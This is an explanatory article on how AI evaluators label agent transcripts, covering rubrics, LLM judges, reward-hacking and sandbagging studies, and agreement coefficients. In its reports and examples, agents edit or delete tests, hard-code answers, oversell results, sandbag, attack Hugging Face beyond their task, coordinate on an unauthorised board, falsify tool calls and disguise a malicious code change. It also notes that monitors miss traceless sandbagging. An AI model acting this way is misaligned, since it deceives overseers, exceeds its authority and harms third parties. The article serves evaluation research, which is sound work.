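# How AI system behaviour is labelled and adjudicated before deployment

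## What is labelled before an AI system is released, and why is a label a judgement?

Before releasing an AI system to customers or the public, developers test it in-house and also bring in outside evaluators. In this pre-deployment testing, the testers give the system questions, tasks or scenarios and study what it does. Some tests measure capability, for instance in hacking or biology, while others check for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing, after which the developer decides whether to release the system. If a result is worrying, the developer may restrict the system, disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

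Results of this kind depend on labels. A label is a recorded judgement that all or part of a test record falls into a defined category, such as the system refusing, cheating, breaking a rule or causing severe harm. A person who reads the records and assigns labels is called a reviewer. Often a second language model does this work, using a prompt that sets out the categories. Such a model is called an LLM judge, or sometimes a scanner, an autograder or a monitor.

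### From transcript to release decision

Reviewers and judges read transcripts, which are full records of individual test runs. Many current tests concern agents. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests agents on problems that take many turns and require tools, such as debugging software. An agent's transcript contains the instruction it received, its messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. If the testers have access to the model's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer, the transcript contains that too. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also lists surrounding data that test software may log, such as timestamps, error codes, file operations and network requests.

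The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents built on nine models through 71 security puzzles. This produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that they are worth reading because a pass rate shows how often an agent failed but not why. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered the provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Counting those runs as plain failures could have led to underestimating what the agents could do.

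Several steps separate the transcript from the release decision. A reviewer or LLM judge labels the transcript using a rubric, which contains the written definitions, examples and edge-case rules for assigning labels. An analyst counts the labels over many runs and reports a rate. Whoever decides on the release weighs that rate with everything else, and the developer may publish it in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. According to NPR, system cards can give little detail about how the evaluators reached their results, so a reader may see the rate without seeing the rubric.

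Mistakes can also happen after the labelling, when people interpret the results. METR (2025), a nonprofit evaluator, released MALT, a set of 10,919 agent transcripts. In 103 of them, an agent tried unprompted to bypass or ignore the constraints of its task. Dividing 103 by 10,919 does not give a cheating rate, because METR found these runs through keyword searches, anomalous scores and some automated classification. METR warns that the frequency of labels in the set is not a meaningful base rate.

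### An invented example

In an invented example, an agent receives some code with the instruction "this is failing its tests, please sort it out." One test expects a function to return 12, but the function returns 10. The agent opens both files, changes the 12 in the test to 10, and reruns the tests, which now pass. It then reports that it has fixed the problem and that all tests pass. It has not changed the function, and its visible reasoning doesn't explain why it changed the test instead.

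Reviewer A labels the run as cheating because the user wanted working code and the agent removed the evidence that the code did not work. Reviewer B labels it as a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, because nothing forbade editing the test and tests do go out of date.

### Facts, rules and motives

Some labels for this run need almost no interpretation. The agent changed the test file and did not change the function, and a program could establish both by comparing the files before and after. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), researchers studied observable facts of this kind. They recorded "curiosity" when an agent opened a file in its task folder that the assignment did not require, and "probing" when it acted outside the folder. They fixed the scoring rules in advance and inferred no intent. A rater agreed with the rule-based scoring on 98.9% of tasks for curiosity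 and 98.4% for probing. The names are more questionable than the labels, though. "Curiosity" describes a state of mind, so a reader who sees it in a table of results could easily mistake a fact about file access for a finding about character.

Calling the edit cheating adds the claim that the agent was not allowed to make it. That claim depends on a rule, and evaluators differ on where the rule comes from. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to permit, through an action that is outside the task's scope or explicitly disallowed by the rules. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, judges by whether the action violated the evaluator's intent, even if it broke no explicit rule and regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. If the evaluator wanted working code, reviewer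 A's case is easy to make under NIST's definition. Under AISI's, A has to show that the test file was outside the task's scope, which B can dispute because the instruction was vague.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) met the same difficulty with real agents in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark that sets programming problems and leaves the test files open to editing. Software detects any change to those files, and a person then decides what the change amounted to. Google's Gemini deleted the test script in six cases, all with a correct solution in place. The researchers attributed this to training that had taught the model to clean up after itself, and classed the deletions as "other misaligned behavior". In another case Gemini modified the script before its last run of the tests. Its solution was correct even by the original script, but they labelled this case reward hacking, their term for pursuing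 the score at the expense of what the designer intended. Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous, with tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on four of those nine and on one of the other 145. An agent can hardly pass some of the ambiguous problems' tests honestly, and the researchers accept that for many of these problems it is also unclear what counts as reward hacking.

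One remedy is to build the rule into the task. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written specification and told agents to put the specification first. An agent can then pass only by violating the specification, so every pass counts as cheating. The wording of the instruction still had a large effect. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest wordings and 1% of the time under the strictest, which told it to stop and point out any flawed test. All the wordings forbade changes to the tests, but the looser ones didn't say what to do when a test and the specification conflict, and the loosest also told the agent to pass every test. These results are a reason to take Reviewer B's complaint about vague instructions seriously, even when the breach is indisputable.

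People agree less readily on whether an agent respected its limits than on file access. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether an agent had stayed within its stated authority and safety limits. Both annotators gave the same label, safe or unsafe, to 128 of 160 transcripts (80%). This figure is only loosely comparable with the 98% above, because the tasks differed and one study compared a rater with fixed rules while the other compared two people. Unlike agreement coefficients, raw percentages also don't correct for chance agreement.

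In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to accomplish some outcome. Applying that label to a false statement requires a claim about what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve. They argue that such claims are difficult at best and may have no settled answer for current models. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door when it does not need to go out. The dog may want its owner to believe that it does, or it may only have learned that whining leads to the garden. To find out, one has to vary the circumstances. If the dog keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner, it is probably acting from habit. A single transcript of the invented agent doesn't allow this kind of comparison, so one would have to repeat the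 task with, say, a notice that the user will read every changed line, and see whether the false report disappears.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, also argue for restraint. They compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour. They cite a study of models playing chess against a strong engine. The researchers counted even an unexpected move as a possible hack because the model might have been trying to confuse the engine, though it might equally have been a bad move. Summerfield and colleagues accept the study's claim that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games. That claim is based on what the model did to the board and doesn't depend on any theory of what it was thinking.

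A model's visible reasoning sometimes helps labellers judge its motive. Smith and colleagues consider labels based on it sound for current models, though perhaps not for later ones. But AISI found that models frequently did not reason about their cheating, and that when asked about it afterwards they often said the action was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood. AISI therefore applies its cheating label "without necessarily implying deceptive intent". METR is similarly careful about runs in which a model gives up early, since the model may have "entirely benign reasons".

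Reviewers can use a rubric to identify harm without judging motive. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of real coding sessions rather than pre-release tests, includes a rubric for "overselling" success. An agent oversells if a user who read only its account would get a wrong picture and the accurate one was available to the agent. The invented agent's closing message probably meets that criterion, whatever its motive. Reviewer B could agree that it does and still reject the word "cheating".

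### What a label attaches to, and what form it takes

Reviewers can label a message, an action, a whole run or a model. If the invented run had forty actions and one of them was the edit, then on A's view the cheating rate is 2.5% counted by action and 100% counted by run. AISI's monitor labels both individual actions and whole runs. METR labels runs, and one run can carry several labels. For refusals, Dubois and colleagues chose the whole transcript, because agents sometimes refuse at first and comply later, and a judge that stopped at the first refusal would miss the later compliance. The choice also limits what a judge can find. In *EvilGenie*, the LLM judge was given the problem and the final solution file, so it could not detect an edited test, and a separate detector had to cover that. A label on a model ("this model cheats") generalises from many runs and holds, at most, for the kinds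 of task and instruction that the testers used.

The simplest label is yes or no. A label can also be a choice among named categories, a count, a place on an ordered scale such as harmfulness from 0 to 5, or a comparison of two transcripts by some criterion. The form matters most for borderline cases. On the unambiguous problems in *EvilGenie*, Anthropic's Claude Code hard-coded answers in 2.1% of its attempts and produced "heuristic" solutions in another 20.7%. Heuristic solutions exploit patterns in the tests or handle only some inputs properly, and Gabor and colleagues gave them their own category. If the only labels had been yes and no, the reward-hacking rate would have been either 2.1% or 22.8%, depending on how the reviewers labelled the heuristic solutions.

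Rubrics deal with hard cases in different ways. The prompt for the LLM judge in *AgentHabit* (2026) requires exactly one label and the passage that decided it, and forbids using "N/A" to avoid deciding a difficult transcript. Transluce also forces a decision but adds a separate flag for a "tough call". Dubois and colleagues considered refusal objective enough for one researcher to label the validation set alone, but then found agents that had abandoned a task while claiming it was unsolvable. They rewrote the definition of indirect refusal to include these agents, which changed the right label for some of the existing transcripts.

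### Reliability and validity

The team could end the argument between A and B with a cruder rubric that labels a run as cheating whenever the agent changes a test file. A and B would then agree every time, and a short program could assign the same labels. The labels would be reliable, meaning that they come out the same under the same conditions. But they would have poor validity, which is how well a label captures what it is meant to capture. The rubric would count Gemini's tidying-up and the honest correction of a faulty test as cheating, and it would miss an agent that left the tests alone and hard-coded the answers.

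*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applies this distinction from measurement theory to the scoring of agents. Whether an agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy and whether it was right to commit to an action are separate questions, and an evaluator that is accurate on one may be inaccurate on another. The scoring criteria in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) include whether a test distinguishes its target from similar phenomena and whether the researchers addressed other explanations. To label the invented run as deception, a labeller would have to rule out a misread instruction and a mere habit of announcing success.

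Whether a label is valid depends on what it is for. If the evaluator wants to score coding ability, the invented run must not count as a success, whatever the agent understood, because the function still returns the wrong number. NIST's definition suits that purpose. This problem also occurs in practice. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the evaluator instead wants to know whether the model deceives its users, the same cheating label is weak evidence.

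Judges can agree closely and still measure the wrong thing. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), two LLM judges scored the riskiness of whole mental-health conversations, and their scores correlated at 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. Clinicians rated single turns, and their ratings correlated at 0.49 with an LLM judge's and at only 0.41 with one another's. Results for whole conversations and single turns are not directly comparable. The researchers reasonably conclude that the judge was at least as reliable as a second clinician. It is harder to establish that the judge measured the right thing, because two models can share a mistake and clinicians who disagree this much are a poor standard for detecting it.

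## How do experts review transcripts, and what do they find?

Reviewers with thousands of transcripts must decide what to look for, which transcripts to open and how to record what they find. Dubois and colleagues, who work at AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organisations, have turned common practice into a seven-step procedure. Reviewers start with a question and a set of data, read transcripts and refine the question. They then build an LLM judge, check it and analyse its labels. Some of the advice comes from a search for cheating that CAISI ran on its own tests, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

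### The question and the data

The first step is to state the purpose of the review, which may be to learn about the agent, such as whether it can solve a coding problem, or about the test, such as whether its result can be trusted. Dubois and colleagues also tell reviewers to learn how the test worked, including the prompts, the tools, the scoring and any limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Otherwise a reviewer might conclude that an agent lacks a skill when it only lacked a tool. In their worked example, agents attempted 40 security puzzles from the Cybench benchmark ten times each and did worse than expected. The researchers wanted to find out whether a fault in the test was the cause.

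The second step is to gather the transcripts in a database that reviewers can filter by model, task or score. In the worked example, the researchers removed empty and incomplete runs and checked that every model had the same number of runs on each test. Whether to drop incomplete runs depends on what the reviewers are studying. They can learn little about capability from a run that crashed for technical reasons. But if they are studying misbehaviour, they should find out why a run stopped before discarding it, because an agent can crash its own run.

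### Choosing what to read

The third step is to read transcripts by hand, which Dubois and colleagues say researchers are often tempted to rush or skip. Reviewers can't read every transcript in a large set, so they need a way to choose which ones to read.

A random sample is the simplest way to estimate how common a behaviour is, but it can miss rare behaviour. If a reviewer reads 100 random transcripts and finds no cheating, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a stratified sample, the reviewer divides the transcripts into groups, such as long and short or passed and failed, and draws from each. Dubois and colleagues advise drawing more heavily from groups that are rare but important, such as mental-health crises that make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations. Such a sample overrepresents crises, so an analyst has to reweight it before quoting an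 overall rate.

Reviewers can also start with unusual results. A run that succeeded in suspiciously few steps may contain a shortcut, and a model that solves hard tasks but fails easier ones may also have used one. Runs that hit a token limit or had repeated tool errors may indicate a fault in the test.

Keyword search is quick, but reviewers have to guess which words the agent used. In the Cybench example, the researchers found a few refusals by searching the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". When they read further, they saw that models refused in many different ways, and that some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword.

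Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some of the chosen transcripts in full, checking only the start and end of others, and sometimes reading just the five turns before and after a moment of interest. The last method would be risky for the invented agent that changed a test to make it pass. The turns around the edit would show what the agent did, but in a run of forty actions they might leave out the vague instruction at the start, which reviewers A and B disagree about.

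### From notes to a rubric

The fourth step is to narrow the broad question to one that a reviewer can answer from the transcript. For example, "Why did the agent fail?" becomes "Did it fail because it refused?" The reviewer then lists signs of refusal. Direct signs include phrases such as "I'm not able to", and indirect signs include changing the subject and spending the run on side activities. When the question is about capability, Dubois and colleagues recommend dealing with faults in the test environment first, since a broken tool and a weak agent can produce the same score.

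The drafters write the rubric from the reviewer's notes and the list of signs. For each category, it should include examples that fit and examples that do not. Dubois and colleagues also suggest an "other" category for cases the drafters did not foresee. Transluce tried its rubrics on 100 randomly chosen runs, read some of the cases that its LLM judge had flagged as severe, and revised the rubrics accordingly. Reading flagged cases exposes false alarms but not cases the judge missed. Transluce also compared the judge's results with human labels for a small set of transcripts, which can reveal both kinds of error.

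METR's reviewers set out to label reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). As they read, they also found agents that hard-coded answers, tried every possible answer by brute force or showed that they recognised they were being tested, so they added labels for these behaviours. METR labels a run as positive if the agent attempted the behaviour, even if it failed, partly because it is often unclear what success would mean. METR acknowledges that whether an agent attempted something can also be open to interpretation.

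### Labelling blind and citing the passage

For subjective labels, Dubois and colleagues recommend using several reviewers and combining their labels, for instance by majority vote. Ideally, the reviewers see the transcripts in random order and do not know an LLM judge's assessment of them or what result the researchers expect.

The same reasoning applies to the model's name and the automated score. A reviewer who knows that a run passed may judge an odd edit more leniently, and one who has heard that a certain model cheats may be too quick to see cheating. But it is hard to hide a model's identity from someone who reads many transcripts. In UK AISI's study of 6,390 transcripts, one model used idiomatic or emotional language in about 30% of the messages checked, and the others used almost none. The score is easier to withhold, but if the team selects transcripts by score, someone other than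 the reviewer has to select them.

CAISI did not blind the LLM judges in its cheating review. NIST says they received the original score and information about the intended solution, such as the official fix for a software bug. Judges have good reason to see the intended solution, because without it they may be unable to tell an ingenious answer from a shortcut. The case for showing them the score is weaker, and a team could provide the solution without the score.

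Reviewers should cite the passage that supports each label. For the invented agent, a reviewer would cite the action that changed 12 to 10 in support of "cheating", and the closing message in support of "overselling". A colleague could then check both labels without reading all forty actions. Dubois and colleagues report that LLM judges sometimes claim to have found things that are clearly not in the transcript, and that making them cite the relevant section reduces such claims. A label of "benign" takes longer to check because no single passage can support it, so the colleague has to read the whole run.

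### Refusals in AISI's security tests

The nine models in AISI's study came from two developers, which it calls A and B. Each model attempted each of the 71 security puzzles ten times. The researchers first read a sample of failed runs from ten of the puzzles. They then computed the length of every transcript and counted its messages and tool calls. Finally, they used keyword searches and an LLM judge to check what the agents had written.

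While reading transcripts, AISI noticed that a model called B4 kept refusing, and confirmed this from the transcript lengths. About 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in those transcripts were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually sent the apology through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve tasks it had not tried.

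The full study's keyword search found a standard refusal phrase in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and a usage-policy flag in 31% of B5's. AISI's shorter account of the study leaves out B4's refusal figure and attributes B5's refusal figure and policy flags to two different agents.

Some agents gave up without refusing. They declared the task impossible, asked the user for help, or summarised their progress and stopped calling tools. One wrote a farewell that began "My dearest friend". Keyword searches are little use for finding such messages, so AISI had GPT-4.1 judge whether each message contained the equivalent of a given statement, such as that the task could not be solved with the information provided. GPT-4.1 read the messages one at a time because its answers were more reliable that way than on whole transcripts. On ten puzzles that no model solved, three of B's models made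 a statement like this in 20% to 60% of their messages. Checking for one statement cost about £30 for 90 transcripts, so checking all 6,390 would have cost about £2,100.

The evidence for B4's refusals is strong because reading, transcript length, tool counts and keywords all indicate refusal. The figures for agents giving up are less reliable, because GPT-4.1 labelled the transcripts without access to the agents' tool calls or reasoning, and AISI only spot-checked its labels. The researchers at first read only failed runs, so that part of the study was unlikely to find agents that had succeeded by cheating. AISI would have preferred a stricter reading protocol, with a fixed list of features to record and a sampling method that could bound how common each feature was.

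### Searches for cheating

In CAISI's cheating review, LLM judges read the transcripts first. Each judge returned a confidence from 1 to 10 that cheating had occurred, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages, which a person could then look up. CAISI averaged the scores of several judges and reported cases with a mean of at least 5. An average can hide disagreement, because scores of 9 and 1 produce the same result as two scores of 5. NIST (2025) urges other evaluators to search their transcripts for cheating too, and to publish what they find so that others can repair their benchmarks.

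METR had been using LLM judges in a similar way but had no reliably labelled transcripts to test them on, so it built MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts covering 403 software and research tasks and 21 models. METR has published the 7,179 transcripts that involve tasks already open to the public. METR employees and contractors read 2,690 of the 10,919 transcripts, about a quarter.

| Group in MALT | Transcripts | Read by a person? |
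|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour that arose unprompted | 171 | Yes |
| Misbehaviour on METR's instructions | 1,505 | Yes |
| Confirmed benign | 1,014 | Yes |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | No |

Reviewers confirmed some labelled behaviour in 1,676 runs, of which 171 remain after excluding the instructed runs. Those 171 runs have 184 labels in total. Of these, 103 are for ignoring or bypassing constraints, 32 for giving up with ample resources left, 15 for reasoning about elements of the task, and 34 for other behaviours, such as hard-coding. METR searched for candidate cases of reward hacking using keywords that included "hack", "exploit", "fast path" and "METR", and a person read every candidate before METR included it.

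These counts are not base rates, partly because METR searched selectively and some kinds of task produce strange scores more readily than others. The counts may also miss cases in the transcripts that nobody read. METR estimates that 6% of the labels in the presumed-benign group are wrong, which comes to about 490 transcripts. If most of them contain unnoticed misbehaviour, the unread part of MALT has more unprompted cases than the part that people read. The 6% is itself uncertain, because METR derived it from the transcripts it reviewed and says that the choice of which to review was one source of bias.

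METR used the reviewed transcripts to test its LLM judges. Each judge scored each transcript from 0 to 10, and METR measured how well the scores separated runs with misbehaviour from benign runs. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen run with the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen run without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The best judges reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

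METR estimated that its staff could handle a false positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation, which means reading about 50 innocent transcripts for every 1,000 the judge checks. At that rate, its best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging, which METR summarised as "80%-90%".

These results probably overstate how well the judges perform. METR compared runs showing each behaviour only with entirely benign runs and left out runs with other labels, which are harder to tell apart. Most of the sandbagging examples came from models that METR had told to misbehave, and were often obvious. The judges also made some crude mistakes. In one run, the agent had to make a program faster but instead altered the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a score of 0 and wrongly stated that the agent had improved the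 program without "mocking timers", an error that a reader could not have detected from the explanation alone.

### Reading for motive

Most of these labels describe what an agent did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026) used transcripts to try to establish why agents had acted as they did. In July 2026, OpenAI had been running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

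The researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so they could compare an agent's private reasoning with its messages to other agents and its next actions.

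The best evidence for their conclusion does not depend on taking the agents' reasoning at face value. Days before the attack, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they lacked a way to make the flag look legitimate. Their instructions said that only the specified weakness counted, and many agents had tasks that could not be solved using it. They repeatedly wrote that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by other means, but OpenAI's scorer made no such check and would have accepted the flag. It would be hard to tell from the actions alone why agents that had the answers kept working for days. The mistaken belief recorded in their reasoning explains it, and the work that agents assigned to one another on the board fits the same explanation.

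Other parts of the account are less certain. An agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software it had to break into. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget. Wijk and colleagues could not determine why some agents had expected a connection. Agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, and they mentioned helping their peers in their reasoning. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they acted on each other's requests, but investigating that was outside the agreed scope.

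Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers delegated most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They were especially poor at judging motive. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it replied that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some of their anecdotes are too charitable as a result. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one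 of the models in the attack. The researchers did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they could not rule it out.

The researchers' figures for intent also depend on the definition. An LLM judge found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. Both figures count agents that considered tampering, and fewer acted on it. Agents falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. The cases the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot, though they could not rule out better-hidden ones. Falsified tool calls are a problem for reviewers because tool calls are usually the part of a transcript that needs the least interpretation.

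The investigators could not rerun the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They therefore could not test how that model behaved in different circumstances, which is how Smith and colleagues propose telling a purpose from a habit. A useful test would have been to tell the model that no scorer would read its transcript and see whether it still looked for the scorer. Without such a test, the investigators' account of the agents' main aim is a well-supported inference. The support is stronger than any single quotation from the reasoning could provide, but the account applies to the group, and individual agents may have had other reasons. People outside OpenAI have less evidence than the investigators did, because OpenAI allowed the report to quote only thirty pieces of raw reasoning, and the report paraphrases others.

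### Behaviour that reviewers miss

Transcripts are long and expert readers are scarce, so reviewers have to rely partly on software. UK AISI worked with Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing transcripts, which Dubois and colleagues used to build their database, run keyword searches and apply an LLM judge. In October 2026 UK AISI introduced a second open-source tool, Transect, for large evaluations of agents. It is meant to help evaluators follow what an agent did, decide which parts need close study and check their interpretation against the transcript. Checking interpretations was a particular problem in the Hugging Face investigation, where the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages that the researchers struggled to verify.

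Any tool that directs reviewers' attention to some passages draws it away from the rest. If a judge flags only positive cases, Dubois and colleagues advise reviewers to read a sample of what it did not flag. They also suggest running several methods and reading the transcripts on which the methods disagree. METR's experience supports this advice, since its judges missed a few obvious cases of reward hacking that METR found by other means.

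Using more methods does not help when the behaviour leaves no trace in the transcript. An agent that cheats on a coding task usually leaves evidence in its code, and METR found that judges detected reward hacking about as well when the agent's reasoning was hidden, although it had few examples for this comparison. Judges were noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging without the reasoning. If an agent deliberately gives a wrong answer and its reasoning doesn't mention this, the transcript may look just like a weaker model's honest mistake. METR found no severe cases of sandbagging in its existing runs, but this is weak evidence that there were none, since the most skilful cases would be the hardest to see. METR suggests comparing a model's performance across different tasks and evaluations instead, because this might reveal an unexplained drop even if no single transcript looks suspicious.

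## How is agreement between reviewers measured?

Pairs of annotators in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* agreed on 80% of their transcripts, but whether that is good depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. If nearly every transcript is harmless, two careless annotators will agree most of the time, because both will usually write "safe". Several coefficients correct for chance agreement, but they can give very different values for the same labels.

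### The coefficients and the designs they fit

Raw agreement is the share of transcripts to which two reviewers give the same label. Most of the coefficients start from it and have the form

(Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the raw agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The statistician Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, notes that the coefficients he compares share the same Po and differ only in Pe.

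| Measure | Formula | Design it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Po = matching labels ÷ transcripts | Two reviewers, any categories |
| Cohen's kappa | Pe = sum of a × b over the categories | The same two reviewers label every transcript |
| Fleiss' kappa | Pe = sum of p² over the categories | Several reviewers, with equally many labels on each transcript |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − (observed ÷ expected disagreement) | Any number of reviewers, with gaps in the data |
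| Weighted kappa | 1 − (weighted observed ÷ weighted expected disagreement) | Two reviewers and an ordered scale |
| Gwet's AC1 | Pe = sum of p × (1 − p) over the categories, ÷ (q − 1) | Two or more reviewers and unordered categories |

In these formulas, a and b are the shares of transcripts that reviewers A and B, respectively, put in a category, p is the category's share of all the pooled labels, and q is the number of categories. If A labels 30% of transcripts as violations and B labels 20%, then Pe for Cohen's kappa is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.62.

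For Fleiss' kappa, Po is the average share of reviewer pairs who agree. If three reviewers split two to one on a transcript, one of the three pairs agrees, so the transcript contributes a third. The reviewers can be different people for each transcript, which suits crowd work. Krippendorff's alpha also works when transcripts have different numbers of labels, as happens when some reviewers drop out, and it can account for how far apart two labels are.

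When labels form a scale, the size of a disagreement matters. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 5, reviewers who say 1 and 2 nearly agree, but unweighted kappa treats them the same as reviewers who say 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight. If the weight is the square of the distance, confusing 1 with 2 counts as 1 and confusing 1 with 5 counts as 16. Different weights give a different kappa, so a team should publish the ones it chose. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found by simulation that weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the length of the scale. Gwet's AC2 is a weighted version of AC1 for ordered labels.

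### Two sets of transcripts with the same raw agreement

Suppose reviewers A and B each label two sets of 100 transcripts as violations or benign. Violations are common in the first set and rare in the second.

| | Common violations | Rare violations |
|---|---|---|
| Both say violation | 40 | 2 |
| Both say benign | 40 | 78 |
| Only A says violation | 10 | 10 |
| Only B says violation | 10 | 10 |
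| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Pe for Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Pe for AC1 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Agreement on violations | 80% | 17% |
| Agreement on benign | 80% | 89% |

In the first set, each reviewer calls half the transcripts violations, so Pe is 0.5 by either method and both coefficients are 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.60. In the second set, each reviewer calls 12 of the 100 transcripts violations. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 0.12² + 0.88² of the time, or 79%. The reviewers agree 80% of the time, which is barely more, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.05. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.12 × 0.88, or 21%, so the coefficient is 0.75.

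The last two rows show where the reviewers agree. In the second set, each reviewer labelled 12 transcripts as violations, but they had only two of these in common, so four of their 24 violation labels (17%) matched. Nearly all of their agreement is on benign transcripts. Both would report a violation rate of 12%, and a decision-maker who saw only the rates might think they had found the same problem, even though they had flagged mostly different transcripts.

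A low kappa can also depend on very few cases. If each reviewer had still flagged 12 transcripts in the second set but they had agreed on four of them instead of two, kappa would have been 0.24.

### The dispute over rare behaviour

*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) described the fall in kappa as a paradox, along with a second one. For the same raw agreement, kappa can be higher when two reviewers use a category at different rates. Suppose A had called all 20 disputed transcripts in the rare set violations and B had called them all benign. A would have reported 22 violations and B only two. Kappa would have risen from 0.05 to 0.13, even though the reviewers' totals were further apart.

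Gwet takes such results as evidence that kappa estimates chance agreement badly. In his example, two raters classify 125 people by whether they have some trait. Both say yes for 118 people and disagree about the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi, the two-rater equivalent of Fleiss' kappa, is −0.03, which Gwet considers contrary to intuition. Gwet's AC1 for the same ratings is 0.94.

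For AC1, Gwet assumes that a rater either knows the right category or guesses, and that agreement is due to chance only if at least one of the two raters guessed. A guess is equally likely to land in either category, so when someone guesses, the raters agree half the time. The guesses can't be observed directly, so Gwet estimates their frequency from how evenly the labels are spread. His estimate, 4p(1 − p), reaches its maximum of 1 when the labels are split evenly between the categories and is close to 0 when nearly all fall in one. Multiplying it by a half gives his Pe of 2p(1 − p).

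The case for AC1 is clearest when reviewers' skill stays the same. Suppose two reviewers each label 90% of violations and 90% of benign transcripts correctly, and make their mistakes independently.

| True share of violations | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 | Agreement on violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 82% |
| 5% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 36% |
| 1% | 82% | 0.07 | 0.78 | 17% |

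Kappa falls from 0.64 to 0.07 as violations become rarer, even though the reviewers are equally good in every row. In Gwet's model, these reviewers guess on a fifth of the transcripts and their true reliability is always 0.78. AC1 is very close to that value when violations are rare but too low when they are common.

A defender of kappa can accept this arithmetic and still argue that kappa should fall as violations become rarer, because the labels become much worse at separating violations from everything else. When 1% of transcripts contain violations, only about one in twelve of the transcripts each reviewer flags is a real violation. The rest are mistakes, and the two reviewers mostly make them on different transcripts.

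The defender could also point to a reviewer who labels every transcript benign without opening any. In the set with rare violations, this reviewer would agree with A on 88 of 100 transcripts, more than B, who read them. Cohen's kappa for this reviewer and A would be 0, while AC1 would be 0.86, higher than the 0.75 for A and B.

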